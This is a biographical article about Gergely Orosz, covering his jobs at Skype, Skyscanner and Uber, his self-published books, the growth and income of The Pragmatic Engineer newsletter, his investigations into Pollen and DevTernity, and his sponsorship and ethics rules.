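# Gergely Orosz: from Uber engineering manager to The Pragmatic Engineer

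## The engineering career: JP Morgan, Skype, Skyscanner and Uber

Gergely Orosz is a Hungarian software engineer who lives in Amsterdam and writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about how technology companies build software and treat the people who build it. It had 1.1 million subscribers in June 2026, according to *Az AI-korban már Zuckerberg is pánikol* (Bőle, 2026), the introduction to a Hungarian podcast interview. Engineers read it largely because Orosz did the work himself before writing about it. A reader quoted on his home page says that before the newsletter, you had nobody to turn to unless you had a mentor with that kind of experience.

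Orosz spent most of four years at Uber as an engineering manager, responsible more for people and delivery than for writing code. Most of what we know about his earlier jobs comes from his own blog posts and several interviews he gave in late 2020. These accounts are more consistent with one another than later profiles by other people are. His newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, runs on Substack, a platform for free and paid newsletters. Much of it covers Big Tech, the largest technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

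### First jobs and JP Morgan

Orosz studied computer science in Hungary and at first hated programming. He told The Changelog in *Growing as a software engineer* (2020) that he was bad at C, his first language, and stayed mainly because dropping out would have been embarrassing. For the last two years of his degree, he also worked full time at a small local company that made content management systems, which people use to edit websites.

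In about 2009 he moved to Edinburgh and could not get an interview. He had been top of his class, and his team had come third worldwide in the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's software competition. But his CV carried a photo, a birth date and the word "Hungarian" on its first line, and he had no British experience. Recruiters put it at the bottom of the pile, he explained in Tech Lead Journal's *Tech Resumes & Learnings From Uber Engineering Manager* (2020). By the time a financial consultancy called, he had over-prepared, using a Stanford course on how to pass Google's interview. The firm, which hired about one candidate in a hundred, took him on, and he stayed two years. He later drew on the rejections for a book on CVs.

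Orosz then moved to London and spent about a year at JP Morgan, where he built trading software and worked alongside the traders. He found the finance interesting but the engineering less so. In his spare time he made apps for Windows Phone, Microsoft's smartphone system, which led Microsoft to call him about a new product. He said no at first because he had a supportive boss and expected a promotion, but he changed his mind after a bad night's sleep.

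### Skype and Skyscanner

Microsoft had just bought Skype and had a policy of leaving acquisitions alone for 18 months, which is why Orosz usually says he worked at Skype. The new product was Skype for the Xbox One games console. A month in, the team learned that the console would ship without support for C#, the language Microsoft had hired them to write, and that they would have to use web technologies instead. Some colleagues talked of quitting. Orosz complained with them for a few weeks, then learned JavaScript properly and recorded a course on WinJS, the framework the team had to use. By his count, a million people used the product in launch week.

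He moved on to Skype for Web, a competitor to Google Hangouts. The London office had grown from 70 or 100 engineers to 350 in two years, but Microsoft then stopped replacing people who left, and Orosz took this as a sign to leave too. The office closed two years later. *Leaving big tech to build the #1 technology newsletter*, from Lenny's Newsletter, gives his whole stay at Skype as three years.

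At Skyscanner, a flight-search company, his title was principal engineer ("just honestly a fancy title", he said later). Some profiles mistakenly call him a founding engineer of Skyscanner, probably because he described himself on Lenny's Podcast in November 2022 as a founding engineer of an acquisition. Skyscanner had bought a startup to get its two founders, and it hired Orosz to build a product with them. The three of them made up the London office, which grew to about 60 people over the next year and a half. He became a manager there by accident, when his bosses told him to hire some mobile developers and he had to work out for himself how to look after them.

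The interviews include few exact dates for these jobs, but two years in Edinburgh, one at JP Morgan, three at Skype and a year and a half at Skyscanner account for the time from 2009 to the middle of 2016, when Uber made its offer.

### The 2016 rewrite of Uber's app

Uber hired Orosz as a senior engineer, a step down in title, and doubled his pay. Life Engineered's *Gergely Orosz on Tech's Entry-Level Crisis and What Comes Next* (2025) also reports this trade-off. Most of the money was stock in Uber, which had not yet gone public, and Orosz thought of it as a lottery ticket. But he knew that Uber wanted a payments system that complied with Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on financial controls at listed companies. This meant Uber was probably planning to go public, which it did in 2019.

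He arrived during Helix, a from-scratch rewrite of Uber's passenger app. The company's reason, according to *Engineering the Architecture Behind Uber's New Rider App* (Tran and Zhu, 2016), was that Uber had begun as a way to order premium black cars but now sold a range of products in hundreds of cities, and it wanted an app whose structure matched. The new app used Swift, Apple's programming language, and RIBs, an architecture Uber designed so that hundreds of engineers could work on one app at once.

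Orosz told his side, with journal entries from the time, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Uber's Crazy YOLO App Rewrite, From the Front Seat*. Extracts in the blog post *Uber's Crazy YOLO App Rewrite* (2021) give the deadline as 16 September, less than three months away, with every screen not just ported but redesigned. Compiling the app from scratch took 25 to 30 minutes. On the podcast More Than Code in late 2020 he described about 16 streams of work, each with its own estimates and each behind. He told people in his first week that the project would be late, and they told him not to worry. Three weeks on, his manager asked him to be its project manager. (He was coordinating ten or twenty people, so this must mean Amsterdam's share of the work and not the whole rewrite.)

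The team had about four weeks left to do what looked like three months' work. They cut scope, put their strongest engineers on the app's essential parts, cut scope again and worked through weekends. Orosz considered the app they shipped good enough.

His figures for the size of the effort don't match. He told More Than Code that 400 engineers worked on about two million lines of code, but the summary of a conference talk in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Talks and Podcasts* gives the figure as 200 engineers, who finished in three months. An outside source, Surfing Complexity's *Ubers adventures in the adaptive universe* (2020), also describes the disorder, including trouble with the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces of code into an app. Apple recommended no more than six shared libraries, but Uber had 92, and the new app, which should have been faster than the old one, took eight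 to twelve seconds to start. An engineer worked around the problem with a custom script.

### Manager of the payments teams

Orosz was later glad that he had joined as an engineer, because he spent roughly his first six months learning the code. Everyone in Amsterdam, some 30 people, reported to one manager at the time, and Orosz offered to share the load. Uber first made him an apprentice manager, through a programme that involved an application, interviews with a director and training, but no raise. His bonus fell because the company now compared him, a beginner, with other managers. Apprentices who disliked the job could safely return to engineering.

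In his farewell email, published in The Pragmatic Engineer's *My Unforgettable Uber Ride*, he listed the teams in order: Rider Payments, Wallet/PEP and Web Payments, Money Mobile Platform and Uber Pay. Such a team's work included adding payment methods like Venmo, Paytm in India or iDEAL in the Netherlands. Uber's Amsterdam office grew from about 25 engineers to about 150 in these years, and Orosz ended up managing a group of about 30, including another manager.

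Orosz had everyone on his team take a turn leading a project, starting with the most senior engineer and ending with the most junior, who had a senior colleague responsible for helping them succeed. He told each leader what he expected, such as regular updates and early warning of risks, but tried not to say how to do it. He claims that nobody on his team left the company in four years, until the layoffs. He also likes to tell how the app showed only a generic apology when a payment failed, which everyone knew was poor. An engineer proposed a fix and estimated with a data scientist that it might bring in $1 million or $2 million a year, but it brought in ten times that. No one else has checked these stories about his own team, but they explain his later preference for companies that let engineers talk to customers and choose problems.

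On The Pragmatic Engineer's about page, Orosz writes that he shipped "a part of" Uber's payments system, which handled around $65 billion a year in more than 60 countries by 2019. That figure, the best-known from this period, is the volume of the whole system. Uber had run separate payment systems for riders and drivers, and it needed a single one once it also had food delivery and freight. A staff engineer, a rank above senior, led the design, and the team wrote it together. Orosz told Tech Lead Journal that his team came to own several of the systems behind payments, but that he pushed no code to them himself; he learned how they worked by reading the specifications and questioning the staff engineers. YesPress' *Gergely Orosz* therefore overstates his role when it says he helped architect the systems, and its "six years at Uber" is also wrong.

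### The blog

For years Orosz had kept a personal blog that hardly anyone read. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, says he started the Pragmatic Engineer blog in 2015, but in late 2020 Orosz recalled starting it three or four years earlier, in 2016 or 2017. He was prompted by Jeff Atwood, a programmer whose blog *Coding Horror* he admired and who advised people to publish on a fixed schedule. Orosz published six or seven weekly posts, saw no result and gave up. A few months later, one of those posts reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and discuss links.

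That post, "A Comment is an Invitation for Refactoring", argued that if code needs a comment to explain it, something is wrong with the code and the programmer should rewrite it until it is clear. Readers were sharply divided, and Orosz has since softened his view.

A more useful post grew out of a meeting about payments. A visiting engineer from San Francisco said that a system was eventually consistent because strong consistency was not a requirement. Orosz asked who in the room knew what that meant, and nobody raised a hand. So he wrote a plain explanation of the few concepts people need to discuss distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines. One is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect, so a customer whose phone sends a payment twice pays only once. Readers translated the post into several languages.

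In 2021, after leaving Uber, Orosz published his most cited article, *The Trimodal Nature of Software Engineering Salaries in the Netherlands and Europe*, in The Pragmatic Engineer. He argued that Dutch engineers work in three pay markets that overlap very little, rather than in one. The markets differ in whom employers compare themselves with. Some companies look only at their local competitors, some want to beat every employer in the local market, and a few, including Uber, compete for people across a region or the world. An engineer in the first market may not know that the third exists, which would explain why many had noticed no real change in salaries while Orosz, as a hiring manager, saw them rise.

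His own move from London fits the pattern. He thought his base salary of about £90,000 at Skyscanner was close to the top of the market until Uber doubled his package. In his best year at Uber he made $320,000 to $330,000, including stock. The original evidence for the model was one hiring manager's view. Orosz later added that dozens of hiring managers had confirmed it for other countries, though they were people who chose to write in, not a representative sample. *The Trimodal Nature of Tech Compensation Revisited* (2024) added more data and put the pay gap between similar jobs in the same market at two to four times.

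### Leaving Uber

Orosz left Uber in October 2020, according to AI Engineer's speaker page, a little over four years after he joined. His farewell email was mostly advice. He told colleagues to be nosy, to read the reports on other teams' outages and talk to people outside engineering. He had read one internal design document more than ten times before he understood it. He also told them to promise less and deliver it, and to fix what was broken or find someone who could. He credited this last habit with getting him into management. Once they were used to constant change, he wrote, they should start making changes themselves.

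Orosz gave Tech Lead Journal more detail on how he promised less. He never refused a request outright, but asked what the new work would bring in and named the project that would have to stop to make room for it. He said that at least half the time, the person asking had no estimate of the return.

Orosz's explanation for leaving Uber has changed a little over time. In interviews in late 2020, he talked about opportunity. He had promised himself a review after four years, had savings from Uber's stock, and thought a crisis was a good time to start a company. He also told The Changelog that he missed small teams and was not looking forward to managing managers. On Lenny's Podcast in 2022, he put more emphasis on the layoffs. He remembered thinking "What am I doing here?" after the pandemic hit Uber hard, he had to let go 15% or 20% of his group, and the plans they had made together no longer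 made sense.

Orosz discussed leaving Uber again in July 2026, in a question-and-answer episode of his podcast. The Pragmatic Engineer's show notes list a segment of about seven minutes on his move from Uber to writing. According to YouTube Summaries' *Career, Hiring, and AI Advice* (2026), a machine-made summary, he cited the layoffs and his dislike of being a middle manager, who has to keep both the team and the bosses happy through politics and reorganisations. Both reasons match what he had said before. According to the same summary, he left with about $400,000 in vested stock (shares that were his to keep). That is plausible for someone on his pay, but the summary is the only source for the figure. He planned to live on the money while he finished a book, which he thought would take six months, and then start a company selling internal engineering tools like those Uber had built for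 itself.

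## The books and the launch of the newsletter

In *My learnings a year into writing a paid newsletter*, Orosz wrote that his plan B was to look for another job as an engineer or engineering leader if his plan to start a company failed. He never needed to, but he didn't pursue the company for long either. By the summer of 2021, he had published three books, though not the one he had left Uber to finish, and he was no longer sure he wanted to start a company.

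### Why he dropped the startup

According to YouTube Summaries, Orosz considered turning an Uber tool into a product. The tool was for reviewing RFCs, the design documents that engineers there shared for comment before building something. But he told Lenny's Podcast that when he asked himself why he wanted a startup, his only reasons were that he missed working in a team of about ten and wanted the money.

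So he worked out what the company might earn him. If it became worth a billion dollars, and five or six rounds of investment left him with 5% of it, he would have $50 million before tax after about ten years' work. He thought that after buying things he didn't need, he would probably want to make videos and write books about what he knew. He was already doing that, and he would have to stop for those ten years because he would owe his investors his full attention.

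Orosz had expected to earn nothing that year, but two of his books brought in about $100,000 in their first twelve months. He disliked the uncertainty, since a day's sales might come to $10 or $300. A paid newsletter would bring in recurring revenue, and Lenny Rachitsky, the host of Lenny's Podcast, had published early figures from his own newsletter that made the idea look realistic.

Orosz also thought he knew who would buy a newsletter. When he became a manager at Uber, his own manager told him to find a publication that would help him in the job and expense it, up to about $500 a year. The best he could find was *Harvard Business Review*, which he subscribed to for two years, though most of it meant little to him. In *More than one million readers* (2025), he adds that he offered the magazine an article on engineering management and got no reply. If other engineers at large companies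 had a similar budget and couldn't find anything useful to spend it on, they might pay for the kind of publication he had wanted. Many subscribers now charge the newsletter to their employers, and Orosz provides a draft email for requesting approval.

### Three short books

Orosz's first book, *The Tech Resume Inside Out*, explains what a good CV for a software engineer or engineering manager looks like. He had read hundreds of CVs as a hiring manager, and he consulted 20 recruiters and managers with more experience than he had, according to *Books*, a page on his blog. He published the book himself. Will Larson, whose own book, *Staff Engineer*, was a month or two behind, thanks Orosz in *Self publishing Staff Engineer* for saving him "many dozens of hours".

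Orosz had not planned to write the second book. About two months after leaving Uber, he mentioned online that he had drafted a very long blog post on building large mobile apps. He usually got three or four messages a day on Twitter, but this time he got 20 in an hour from people asking to read the draft, and one of them suggested an ebook. He put the other book aside for two months and wrote *Building Mobile Apps at Scale*, which covers 39 engineering problems in large iPhone and Android apps and the industry's usual solutions. Sponsors paid for it at first, so it was free to readers for two months.

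*Growing as a Mobile Engineer*, a companion volume, has 30 pieces of career advice. Orosz wrote it for mobile engineers who want to reach senior level or get past the "glass ceiling" that he says many companies have for them.

### The Software Engineer's Guidebook

Orosz's fourth book took four years. In 2019 an engineer who had just joined his group at Uber asked how to get from mid-level to senior, and Orosz wished he had a book to give them. He thought writing one would take six to twelve months.

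Before Orosz approached any publisher, he tested the material on his blog. He wrote 50,000 words in August 2019 and published parts as posts on subjects such as code review and writing well. He reported in *I'm Writing a Book on Growing as a Software Developer* that readers discussed nearly all of these posts on Hacker News and Reddit, and that the blog had more traffic in three months than in the previous three years.

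Orosz wanted a publisher, and *Four years on writing a tech book* (2025) describes how he came to do without one. He pitched to the three firms he most respected, O'Reilly, Manning and The Pragmatic Bookshelf, but one at a time, because he was sure his favourite would say yes. After two and a half months, his favourite chose a similar book instead. Manning accepted. It had just had to withdraw one of its bestsellers and wanted another book of software career advice to replace it. Orosz signed the contract on 11 January 2020, promising a third of the manuscript by mid-March and all of it by 1 September.

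Orosz's arrangement with Manning lasted between one and three months, depending on which of his accounts you follow. Manning wanted every chapter to open with what the reader would learn and close with a summary. Orosz would need permission to post drafts on social media, and Manning would have the final say on the title. A panel of editors then recommended adding exercises, mini-projects, a "word of the day" and stories with emotion and mystery. "I hated all of them", he writes. He thought the changes would produce a book he wouldn't want to read, so he asked to end the contract. Manning, which had not yet paid him an advance, agreed and returned the rights.

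He later missed the deadlines. Working alone, he wrote in bursts, and a section he had planned at four pages could grow to 20. Two years in, the book was still six months from completion. He started the newsletter partly so that sending out draft chapters as issues would force him to finish. He told Lenny's Podcast that he took the idea from Alexandre Dumas, who wrote *The Three Musketeers* in instalments for a periodical.

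It didn't work, because a newsletter issue could go into more depth than a chapter had room for, and readers wanted to know what was happening now, while the book had to stay useful for years. Orosz estimates in *The Software Engineer's Guidebook: a recap* (2025) that the newsletter delayed the book by another two years. He spent most of the last 18 months editing, partly to remove anything that would become outdated. He still left in a mention of Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini four months after the book was published.

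Orosz's own company published *The Software Engineer's Guidebook*, which is 414 pages long, on 7 November 2023. The book begins with managing a career, including performance reviews, promotions and changing jobs. It then covers the skills that competent developers and senior engineers need, followed by the roles of tech lead, staff engineer and principal engineer. In *Notes on The Software Engineer's Guidebook*, Larson described it as a reference work that touches on most topics and leaves the depth to narrower books. He thought it would be most valuable to new engineers and to people who have worked at only a few companies. That readership is more junior than the subtitle's "senior, tech lead, staff and principal positions" suggests.

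It sold about 40,000 copies in two years, more than 30,000 of them in the first ten months. Royalties over the two years were about $600,000, or $15 a copy. That is high because an author who is also the publisher keeps more of each sale. Amazon keeps 40% of the price of a $40 paperback, which leaves $24. A self-published author gets all of that, less the cost of printing, while a typical 10% royalty would be $2.40. Ebooks are much less profitable, since Amazon takes 70% of the price of the Kindle edition.

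Orosz estimates that he would have earned a quarter to an eighth as much through a publisher. His own comparison with Martin Kleppmann's *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, an O'Reilly book and one of the most successful in the field, shows a smaller gap. Kleppmann earned $477,916 on 108,000 copies in six years, or about $4.40 a copy, and Orosz made a little over three times that per copy. Orosz also had a mailing list of several hundred thousand engineers by the time his book came out, which few self-published authors have.

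Publishers have released the book in German, Korean and traditional Chinese, with Japanese and simplified Chinese editions due in late 2025. The Mongolian translation came from Nasha Tech, a company of about 30 people in Ulaanbaatar that runs a food delivery app. One of its engineers had read the book in English and wanted his colleagues to read it too. Orosz writes in *A startup in Mongolia translated my book* that he agreed and expected to hear nothing more. A professional translator wrote the first draft, and 15 of the company's engineers divided up the technical revision. Nine months after he agreed, Nasha Tech printed 500 copies and invited him to a signing.

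### The launch in August 2021

Orosz had been thinking about a paid newsletter for at least six months, but he doubted that he could write something thorough every week and that he would have enough to write about. Finishing three books in a year settled the first doubt, and listing about 100 topics settled the second. He announced The Pragmatic Engineer on 26 August 2021.

Orosz offered paying subscribers a long article, which he calls a deepdive, every Tuesday, and everyone else one a month. He chose Substack because it was the only big service for paid newsletters at the time and would be easy to leave. He owns the web address and the mailing list, and subscribers' payments go directly to his business. He started the list with 9,000 addresses from an email digest of his blog that he had been sending since 2019.

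He didn't tell his readers that the newsletter was a trial. He planned to work on it full-time for six months and set aside whatever it earned. If it couldn't support him or he didn't enjoy it, he would then close it and refund everyone. He said in 2025 that, at the launch, he thought there was about a 50% chance he would do so.

About 100 people signed up on the first day, before he had published anything. Within a month the newsletter was among Substack's top ten technology publications, and within six weeks it had 1,000 paying subscribers. It reached first place four months after the launch, according to the first-year review. (The 2025 article says three months, but the review is much closer to the event.)

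Orosz warned listeners of Lenny's Podcast not to expect the same, because he had already blogged for six years. He also had more Twitter followers at the launch than he remembered. He told the podcast he had perhaps 10,000, but in his own review, written a few months earlier, he put the number at about 27,000.

The work was harder than he had expected. Most deepdives took two or three weeks from idea to publication, and one on Facebook's engineering culture took more than two months, so he always worked on several at once. He worked about 50 hours a week and wrote through his holidays in the first year. He felt lonely, and guilty about wasting time, although he was producing four or five books' worth of text a year. The weekly deadline did for him what Manning's contract had been meant to do. For the first year he also tracked in a spreadsheet how much his annual revenue had risen a week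 after each article, and some pieces he considered mediocre did very well.

### Where the readers came from

The newsletter grew steadily to 50,000 subscribers in about nine months. Then, in April 2022, Substack introduced Recommendations, which lets one newsletter suggest others to its readers. Part of Orosz's growth came from this change rather than from his writing. By the first anniversary he had more than 150,000 subscribers. Of these, 65,000 had come through Recommendations and Discover, Substack's directory, which by then were together bringing in 70% of new subscribers each month. Another Substack newsletter, Justin Gage's Technically, took almost a year and a half to reach 10,000 subscribers and less than six months to double that. In Sacra's *how Substack earns its 10% take rate*, Gage credits Recommendations with a substantial part of the rise.

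His old blog was by far the largest source of paying subscribers, followed by Twitter, and Substack's own features brought in only about half as many as Twitter. For free subscribers the order was reversed, with the blog bringing in about a fifth as many as Substack. Orosz attributes this to credibility. Someone who came from the blog had probably read him before, perhaps for years, while someone who accepted a recommendation might never have heard of him. The Guidebook also helped, since its draft chapters first brought the blog a large audience. Hacker News, where he had become known as a blogger, sent a lot of traffic, but only about 1% of those visitors signed up, compared with 15% of those who came from the blog.

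The newsletter had 375,000 subscribers at the end of April 2023 and 461,000 later that year. *The Pragmatic Engineer: Three Years* (Orosz, 2024) gives 759,402 for September 2024, and the total passed one million in April 2025. These are Orosz's own counts, which combine free and paying subscribers.

The newsletter gained about 34,000 subscribers a month between September 2024 and April 2025, but growth has slowed sharply since then. Orosz's review of 2025 gives a year-end total of 1,073,929, which implies a gain of only about 9,000 a month after April. The June 2026 figure of 1.1 million is rounded, but it implies an even slower rate. These are net figures, so they don't show whether fewer people are joining or more are leaving.

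### What the newsletter earns

A subscription costs $15 a month or $150 a year as of 2026, according to AI Engineer. Orosz doesn't publish his revenue, but you can estimate it from the number of paying subscribers. In 2022 he said only that he had thousands, a single-digit percentage of all subscribers. YouTube Summaries reports that he said he had more than 10,000 in the July 2026 question-and-answer episode. The Pragmatic Engineer's show notes confirm that he spent about four minutes of the episode on making money as a creator, but they include no figures, so the number comes only from a machine-made summary.

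If it is right, 10,000 people paying $150 a year bring in $1.5 million, and they make up about 1% of the list. Substack's 10% fee reduces that to $1.35 million, before card charges. Discounts for students, groups and readers in poorer countries reduce it further. But the total could also be higher, because people who pay monthly spend $180 a year and "more than 10,000" could mean many more.

Orosz made about $330,000 in his best year at Uber, which would take about 2,200 annual subscriptions to match at today's price. According to the same summary, he matched that pay within four or five months of the launch, and by November 2022 he was saying publicly that he earned more than he had at Uber. The estimate for 2026 is more than four times his best Uber pay, but it is company revenue, from which he has to pay an editor, a researcher and guest authors, who get $4,000 an article. The estimate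 also leaves out the Guidebook, whose royalties averaged about $300,000 a year in its first two years, and the podcast, which has sponsors, although the newsletter takes no advertising.

Orosz gave up the chance to sell the newsletter for its full value. He told Lenny's Podcast that a newsletter like his might be worth four or five times its annual revenue on paper, but that he could sell it only for much less because it depends so heavily on him. He could hire other writers and build a company that runs without him, but otherwise the income will stop when he stops working.

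## News reporting, the podcast and the rules on money

Orosz had no plans to report news when he started the newsletter. In August 2021 a reporter at Wired asked him to comment on the frantic market for engineers. He replied with a few pages, but Wired had already published the article, and he thought it missed everything he had noticed. So he turned his reply into an article for paying subscribers. The New York Times covered the subject six months later, and a recruiter it interviewed made some of the same points.

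Orosz concluded that newspapers were either missing stories about software engineering or didn't want them. In December 2021 he launched The Scoop, a news column that appeared on some Thursdays. At first it was mostly about hiring. Then readers began sending him tips, which he treated as anonymous, and some of the tips became exclusives. In the spring of 2022 he explained how an outage at Atlassian had left customers without Jira, its project-tracking software, for ten days. He also reported on the collapse of Fast, an online checkout startup that closed a year after raising $100 million.

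Orosz had no training as a journalist. He made clear to readers whether they were reading a fact, an unconfirmed report, his analysis or his opinion. He printed rumours if he found them interesting enough, but he labelled them as rumours. The contents list of one October 2022 issue marks items as "Exclusive" or "Analysis".

Orosz also received complaints about what he chose to cover, which labels couldn't settle. Hiring managers told him in 2021 that he made too much of how hot the job market was, and engineers said in late 2022 that he made too much of how worrying it had become. He answered that he could satisfy them only by reporting less of what he saw.

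### Pollen

Pollen was a British company that sold trips to festivals and to events with stars such as Justin Bieber. It raised more than $200 million from investors and went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, on 10 August 2022. In May, Orosz had written about its layoffs, and on 21 July he told subscribers that it would probably go bankrupt. The news site Sifted had also reported in June that Pollen owed refunds to thousands of customers, and City A.M.'s *Taxpayer-backed Pollen on the verge of collapse* credits Sky News with reporting that administrators were standing by.

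In *Inside Pollen's Collapse*, Orosz (2022) asked whether the staff could have seen it coming. He had talked to 20 former employees and read internal documents and company filings. In April 2022 Pollen had announced a $150 million round of investment, but accounts filed in July showed only £0.9 million in new cash from shareholders that year. Pollen told Orosz, though it hadn't said so in the announcement, that the $150 million included earlier loans that had turned into shares and that the rest was debt.

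Meanwhile, the investors' representatives were leaving the board, and nobody told the staff. One resigned on 18 May but spent an hour the next day answering employees' questions as a board member. Pollen had also deducted pension contributions from British employees' pay without passing them on. When American employees complained on Slack in July that their pay hadn't arrived, Pollen shut Slack down for the whole company.

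The most serious findings concern 21 May, when Pollen took $3.2 million in monthly instalments before they were due, on about 16,000 bookings. It told customers that its payment provider had made an error, but Orosz had seen a message in which Pollen's chief technology officer told colleagues that the charges had come from Pollen's own platform. Payday was ten days away, and Orosz used the company's internal salary table to estimate its monthly payroll at $3.0 million to $3.6 million. He asked whether the amount and timing of the charges were a coincidence.

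Orosz put his findings to Pollen before publishing and printed its answers. When Pollen denied that it had stopped paying suppliers in autumn 2021, he checked with a recruitment firm, which confirmed that Pollen hadn't paid it since then.

Most of his figures are close to other people's. He counted about 200 layoffs in May, while IQ (2022), a live-music trade magazine, reported more than 150 in Britain and the United States. *Pollen’s enormous debt left behind* (Orosz, 2022) put the company's debts at £75 million, but the claims it listed add up to £78.6 million, the figure later press reports used. UKTN's *Events startup Pollen’s assets sold for £158k amid HMRC dispute* (2024) reported that the company owed more than £82 million by the time a court ordered its liquidation in December 2023. Pollen's directors had turned down $2.5 million for the assets the day before it went into administration.

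In June 2023 the BBC broadcast a documentary, *Crashed: $800m Festival Fail*. Orosz says he helped its makers behind the scenes, so it isn't fully independent of his work, but they had new documents. CMU's *BBC Three documentary puts the spotlight on the collapse of Pollen* (2023) describes two of them. One was a report by former staff, which suggested that an employee wrote the code for the charges, tested it on 20 May and ran it by hand the next day. The other was a message from a staff member who said the chief executive had asked him to change the code to take payment for a single event, and that he had mistakenly changed the payment plans for several.

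Pollen told the BBC that the code was meant to fix a bug and that one employee had made an error. Mixmag reported that Pollen's founders denied telling anyone to charge customers two or three times. Orosz later added a note to his article saying the BBC had shown that a named executive deliberately overcharged customers. That claim is stronger than these documents support. They suggest that somebody ran the code on purpose, but the employee's message describes the scale of the charges as an accident.

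The two sides also disagree about refunds. The BBC contacted 18,000 customers, and of the 259 who replied, ten said they had got some or all of their money back. In CMU's *Pollen hits out at overcharge claims made in BBC documentary* (2023), a spokesperson says that every customer received a refund or a voucher, and that the BBC had confused these refunds with money owed after the collapse. Only about one customer in 70 replied, and those who had not been refunded had more reason to reply, so the BBC's figure is not a reliable estimate of how many customers went without refunds.

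According to YouTube Summaries, Orosz said in July 2026 that the Pollen article had brought him legal trouble, even though he had fact-checked it heavily. He also had legal trouble over an unpublished investigation of Bunq, a Dutch online bank. He said investigative journalism wasn't for him.

In 2026, Orosz wrote that fraudulent copyright notices had been filed to get his Pollen article removed from Google's search results, and he alleged that Pollen had sent them. The company behind Pollen had been in liquidation for more than two years by then, and Search Engine Roundtable describes false notices as a growing problem that had also affected Press Gazette and Search Engine Land.

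### DevTernity

Orosz published his other well-known exposé on social media in November 2023. It concerned DevTernity, an online conference for developers with tickets costing up to $870. Orosz looked into one of its few women speakers, whose profile linked her to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He told Skift Meetings that friends at Coinbase said she didn't work there, and that he could find no trace of her at Ethereum, a cryptocurrency project. He then identified two more women he believed the conference had invented, one of whom was on the previous year's programme.

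Somebody pointed out to Orosz that the conference kept its website's code in a public repository, where anyone could read the edit history. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, he said the history showed that the first woman's profile had gone up ten months earlier and that the organiser removed the fake profiles once people began asking about them.

The organiser, Eduards Sizovs, accused Orosz of jumping to conclusions and damaging his reputation. Sizovs admitted to only one fake profile. According to a Bloomberg report, *'What a strange tale'* (Lung and Ceron, 2023), he said that he had auto-generated it as a placeholder after a woman dropped out, and that he hadn't meant to make the conference look more diverse. But the profile stayed up for ten months, which is a long time for a placeholder. The grugq, who writes a security newsletter, found the defence hard to take seriously because Orosz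 had pointed to invented women in 2021 and 2022 as well. The evidence for those other profiles comes mainly from Orosz.

Nearly half of the 23 listed speakers had withdrawn by the Monday after Orosz's posts, including Kristine Howard of Amazon Web Services, who would have been the only woman to speak. Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, another speaker, said he had been "duped". Sizovs cancelled the event that Monday and said somebody had set out to damage it.

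### From The Scoop to The Pulse

Orosz had by then given up The Scoop. The Pragmatic Engineer (2023) confirms that the Thursday column became The Pulse that year. Engineers who met Orosz couldn't tell whether they were talking to another engineer or to a journalist who might print what they said, so they held back anything that could identify their company or harm their career. He found this tiring and decided he didn't want to be in the "gossip" business.

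The Pulse has more commentary and fewer exclusives. Orosz needed less time to verify news, and companies became more willing to give him access. Over the next year The Pragmatic Engineer published deepdives on Stripe's engineering culture and on how the hardware startup Oxide built two computers from scratch, and several on AI companies.

In February 2024 Orosz hired his first researcher, Elin Nilsson, who had been an engineer at Spotify for seven years. She could spend months on a subject, which he had never been able to do while writing two articles a week. In April they published an article on Bluesky, a social network that about ten engineers had built.

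A company that cooperates with a reporter can choose what to show, and most engineers would rather explain a working system than payroll failures. Pollen's managers would never have cooperated with a deepdive on their finances. Orosz could report that story only because former employees trusted him to protect them, and the move to The Pulse made such reporting rarer.

He still reports some unwelcome news. His DevTernity reporting came after the change, and his website still invites tips. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that an AI coding tool had copied developers' files to cloud storage unencrypted, and that its maker first responded by blaming the developers.

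### The podcast and the summit

Orosz published several interviews in the newsletter's first two years and none in the third, although he kept having conversations he wished readers could hear. He launched The Pragmatic Engineer Podcast in September 2024. Its first guest was Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Sitemap* for 2024 also lists an episode with Grady Booch on software architecture.

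Orosz planned a podcast episode every second Wednesday. The Pragmatic Engineer had published 71 by August 2026, about 20 more than that schedule required. Episodes are long conversations with one experienced engineer, usually about the guest's career and one technical subject. In July 2026 Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, talked for well over two hours about topics from his first programming job to AI agents. Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal methods (mathematical ways to check software designs), demonstrated the specification language TLA+. The notes to each episode link to related deepdives, so the podcast also advertises the newsletter.

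On 11 February 2026 Orosz held his first conference, the one-day Pragmatic Summit, in San Francisco. People had to apply to attend. According to an attendee's account, *The Pragmatic Summit 2026*, the conference was about AI and software engineering. Speakers came from OpenAI, Uber, Vercel and the coding-tool company Cursor, among others. Orosz gave the welcome and joined three of the sessions, including one with Beck and Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design.

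### The ethics statement

The newsletter depends on readers believing that nobody has paid for its opinions. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement*, Orosz says he accepts no payment in any form to write about a company or product, or to host a podcast guest. The newsletter, the blog and his social media accounts carry no sponsorship or advertising. He pays for his own travel to company events and owns no shares in any listed company.

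He also bans affiliate links, which pay a writer a commission when readers buy something. They earned him $25,000 over two years on his blog and YouTube channel, and he removed them in the newsletter's first year. At that time, he did promote his own job board in free issues, along with his service that matched engineers with employers, which he later closed.

Podcast sponsorship is the main exception. Sponsors usually book a date and appear in whatever episode comes out then, without seeing the episode or its agenda beforehand. The Pragmatic Engineer says that nobody can pay to have a particular guest on, and that Orosz takes no pitches from companies or PR agencies. They still send them, and he once replied publicly after getting more than 50 such requests in a month.

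Orosz sends out podcast episodes through the newsletter, which blurs the line between the sponsored podcast and the sponsor-free newsletter. The episode notes begin with the sponsors' names and slogans. On its page for potential sponsors, The Pragmatic Engineer offers terms of at least four months and 500,000 to 650,000 views per episode in the first 30 days. It also says that "listeners and readers" should form a relationship with sponsors.

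Podcast sponsors can also be the subjects of articles. Antithesis, which sells software testing, sponsored all five episodes from 1 July to 12 August 2026. The notes for the episode on formal methods list a recommended deepdive about debugging that has Antithesis in its title. This isn't evidence that Antithesis paid for an article. If a product interests Orosz's readers, he has good reason to write about it, and the company that makes it has good reason to sponsor him. But readers can't easily tell whether the coverage or the sponsorship came first.

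### Investments after 2022

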